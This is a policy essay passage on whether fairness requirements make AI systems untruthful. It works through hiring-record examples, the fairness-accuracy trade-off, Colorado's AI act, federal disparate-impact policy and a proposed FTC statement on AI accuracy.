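The charge that fairness makes AI untruthful does not depend on the details of Colorado's law. Women get breast cancer far more often than men. A model that reflects this difference works, and altering it to give men and women the same risk would make it useless to doctors. On this view, the same holds for any real difference between groups, however unwelcome. Even if the developer means well, people who rely on the altered model will make worse decisions.

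The best-known example is from February 2024, when Google's Gemini image generator drew people of various ethnicities and both sexes in response to requests for popes, America's Founding Fathers, Vikings or German soldiers of the 1940s. Google stopped Gemini from generating pictures of people within weeks of launching the feature. It said it had tuned the system to show a range of people and had not allowed for requests where a range was plainly wrong. President Trump cited the episode in a July 2025 order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which required federal agencies to buy only language models that are "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral.

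A user who asked Google's image generator for a German soldier of 1943 got a historically false picture, which almost anyone would call a failure. But no particular race or sex is correct for a picture of "a doctor", and a generator that drew only white men would misrepresent the profession. Google's mistake was to apply a policy that is reasonable for general requests like this one to requests for historical images.

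*Fairness through Difference Awareness* (2025), by Wang, Phan and colleagues, reports similar failures in language models. The researchers wrote about 16,000 questions to test whether models treat groups differently when they should. Some questions concern facts. For instance, the American military draft applies to men but not women, so a model that treats the sexes alike gets the law wrong. Others concern values, such as whether calling Muslims terrorists is more harmful than calling girls terrorists. After testing ten models, the researchers found that a model could do well on ordinary fairness tests and still do badly on theirs, and that some common methods of reducing bias could make the problem worse.

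This is good evidence that a developer can damage a model by teaching it to ignore group differences. But Wang, Phan and colleagues regard telling groups apart in the right circumstances as part of being fair, and don't treat the damage as something fairness requires. Their factual questions also have answers that anyone can look up, whereas an employer's records of who was "qualified" may contain past mistakes.

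### When the records are wrong

Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and 50 of each are qualified. The employer's records list 50 men and only 40 women as qualified, because past managers overlooked ten qualified women. A developer could build three models that each label applicants as qualified or unqualified.

| Model | Men labelled qualified | Women labelled qualified | Accuracy against the records | Accuracy against the truth |
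|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the records | 50 | 40 | 100% | 95% |
| Recognises everyone who is qualified | 50 | 50 | 95% | 100% |
| Copies the records, then adds ten women at random | 50 | 50 | 95% | About 92% |

The second model is fairer and more accurate than the first, whose outputs show a difference between men and women that does not exist. But a tester who has only the records will give the first model a perfect score and conclude that replacing it with the second would lower accuracy by five percentage points.

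The critics are partly right about the third model, because its developer made the numbers equal without finding out who is qualified. Of the 60 women the records reject, only ten are qualified, so choosing ten at random will pick fewer than two qualified women on average. The model therefore mislabels about 17 people, while the biased records it started from mislabel ten. It is less truthful than those records even though it selects exactly the right number of women.

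The second and third models look identical when judged against the records. To tell them apart, the employer needs other evidence, such as a work test that everyone takes. That evidence might show that the records were right and only 40 women were qualified, in which case the first model would be perfect and any developer who raised the number to 50 would be adding mistakes. Critics of fairness requirements are entitled to ask for this evidence before anyone changes a model, but a company needs it equally to defend its model as truthful.

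### When fairness costs accuracy

Some fairness requirements do reduce accuracy. Suppose that 60 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women are qualified, and a perfect model picks exactly those 100 people. If a rule requires it to pick the same number from each group, it must make mistakes. If it picks 50 of each, it leaves out ten qualified men and includes ten unqualified women, which is 20 errors among 200 people. Picking 45 of each also produces 20 errors, 15 among the men and five among the women.

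In general, let *p* be the qualified share of one group and *q* the smaller qualified share of another group of the same size. If the model picks the same share *s* of each group, with *s* between *q* and *p*, it must wrongly reject at least *p* − *s* of the first group and wrongly accept at least *s* − *q* of the second. These add up to *p* − *q* for any *s* in that range, and any *s* outside it only adds errors. The lowest possible error rate across both groups is therefore (*p* − *q*)/2, or 10% here. This minimum grows with the real difference between the groups and is zero when there is none.

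A perfect model already satisfies a rule that instead requires equal error rates, since it makes no errors. Changing an imperfect model to satisfy the rule may make it worse in some other respect, as Amsterdam's developers found.

In other situations fairness and accuracy improve together. The hospital's system would have found more sick people if its label had been illness instead of cost, and face recognition that can tell Black women apart makes fewer mistakes overall. Developers may also find several models that are about equally accurate but make different mistakes, as Black, Raghavan and Barocas discuss in *Model Multiplicity* (2022). A developer can then choose the model that burdens one group less and lose almost no accuracy.

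An output can be false if it is a statement, such as "this applicant has a 30% chance of defaulting", but not if it is a decision, such as "offer her the loan", though the decision may be unwise. After the *Test-Achats* ruling, European insurers could no longer charge men and women different prices, but they could still estimate honestly what each group cost. Similarly, a lender that wants to treat groups more equally can openly change its lending policy without changing its estimates. If it secretly alters the estimates, it misleads anyone who relies on them.

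American employers have less freedom to do this. Since 1991 federal law has banned them from adjusting test scores, or using different pass marks, based on race or sex. Adding ten women at random to equalise the numbers would therefore be legally risky as well as inaccurate. The lawful way to deal with biased records is to get better evidence or a better test.

The claim that Colorado's 2024 act forced false results is therefore weak as a reading of the act. The act covered only *unlawful* differences, and an employer can generally defend a test with unequal results if it predicts job performance. Tech Policy Press also notes that the act did not expressly require anyone to build in ideological bias. The claim is more plausible as a prediction of how developers would behave. A developer cannot know how each customer will justify an unequal result, so one that feared a $20,000 fine might have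 removed every difference, true or false. Nobody can test that prediction, because the state never enforced the act.

### The federal retreat from disparate impact

The dispute over Colorado's law is part of a wider federal campaign against liability for disparate impact. In an April 2025 order, *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy*, President Trump made it federal policy to eliminate this liability as far as possible and told agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority. He argued that this liability pushes employers to consider race and to balance their workforces by group to avoid lawsuits.

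The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission then moved to close complaints that rested only on disparate impact by the end of September 2025. In December the Justice Department repealed its own disparate-impact rules for organisations that receive its funding, and the health department announced a similar change in July 2026. But the order cannot repeal a statute. Congress wrote disparate impact into federal employment law in 1991, and workers can still sue their employers for it. If courts accepted the Justice Department's constitutional argument against Colorado, that federal provision would also be at risk.

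The President's worry about group balancing is reasonable, as the model that adds women at random shows. But if the government looks only for intentional discrimination, it could miss the model that copies the records. Its developer never meant to disadvantage women and may not have used sex as an input. The model would also meet the four-fifths rule exactly, since 40 women to 50 men is a ratio of 0.8. Without a law on unintended effects, a regulator would have little reason to check whether the records were right.

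### Truth and equal treatment as part of working

On 1 July 2026 the FTC proposed a statement that would treat the charge of untruthfulness as a consumer protection matter. President Trump had requested the statement in his December order, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter (2026). The FTC would use the same section of its founding act that it used against Rite Aid, this time against companies that steer a system's outputs towards undisclosed aims. According to the law firm Steptoe, the FTC reasons that people generally use AI to get accurate answers, so a company that alters those answers contrary to what users reasonably expect may be deceiving them.

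The FTC would not accept compliance with a state law as an excuse. According to its summary in Compliance Alliance's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), a company might avoid deception by being open about its model's aims. The FTC named Colorado as a state that seemed to coerce companies into altering outputs, although legislators there had already voted to drop the duty to prevent discrimination. It also argued that federal law overrides such state laws where they conflict.

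EFF (2026), a digital rights organisation, urged the FTC to withdraw the proposal. It argued that the proposal would breach the First Amendment by making the FTC the judge of which AI outputs are accurate enough, and that the FTC had no authority to override state laws that Congress had left in place. EFF also warned that such vague rules would let officials put improper pressure on developers.

The proposal depends on distinguishing steering from ordinary error, which can be difficult. Honest mistakes would not in themselves count as deception (Spencer Fane, 2026). xAI's complaint describes a test in which a blogger asked four chatbots whether to walk or drive to a petrol station 100 feet away to get fuel for a car. Only Grok answered "Drive". xAI took the other answers as a sign of "some form of eco-bias", but the chatbots may simply have failed to account for the need to have the car at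 the pump.

xAI and the FTC consider a model faulty if its maker has steered it away from the truth, even if it does exactly what its maker wanted. In 2024, Colorado's legislators took much the same view of a product whose maker had not taken reasonable care to keep it free of unlawful discrimination. Each side treats its own norm as a requirement for a system to be fit for sale, and regards the other's as political interference.

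A defender of the federal position could reply that truth is different because accuracy is the task itself. That is convincing for a chatbot that answers questions about history, but less convincing for hiring software, which an employer buys to choose suitable people without breaking the law. The employer could reasonably expect the software not to discriminate unlawfully. If reasonable expectations are the test, a vendor that knew its tool overlooked capable women and didn't say so could also be deceiving its customers.
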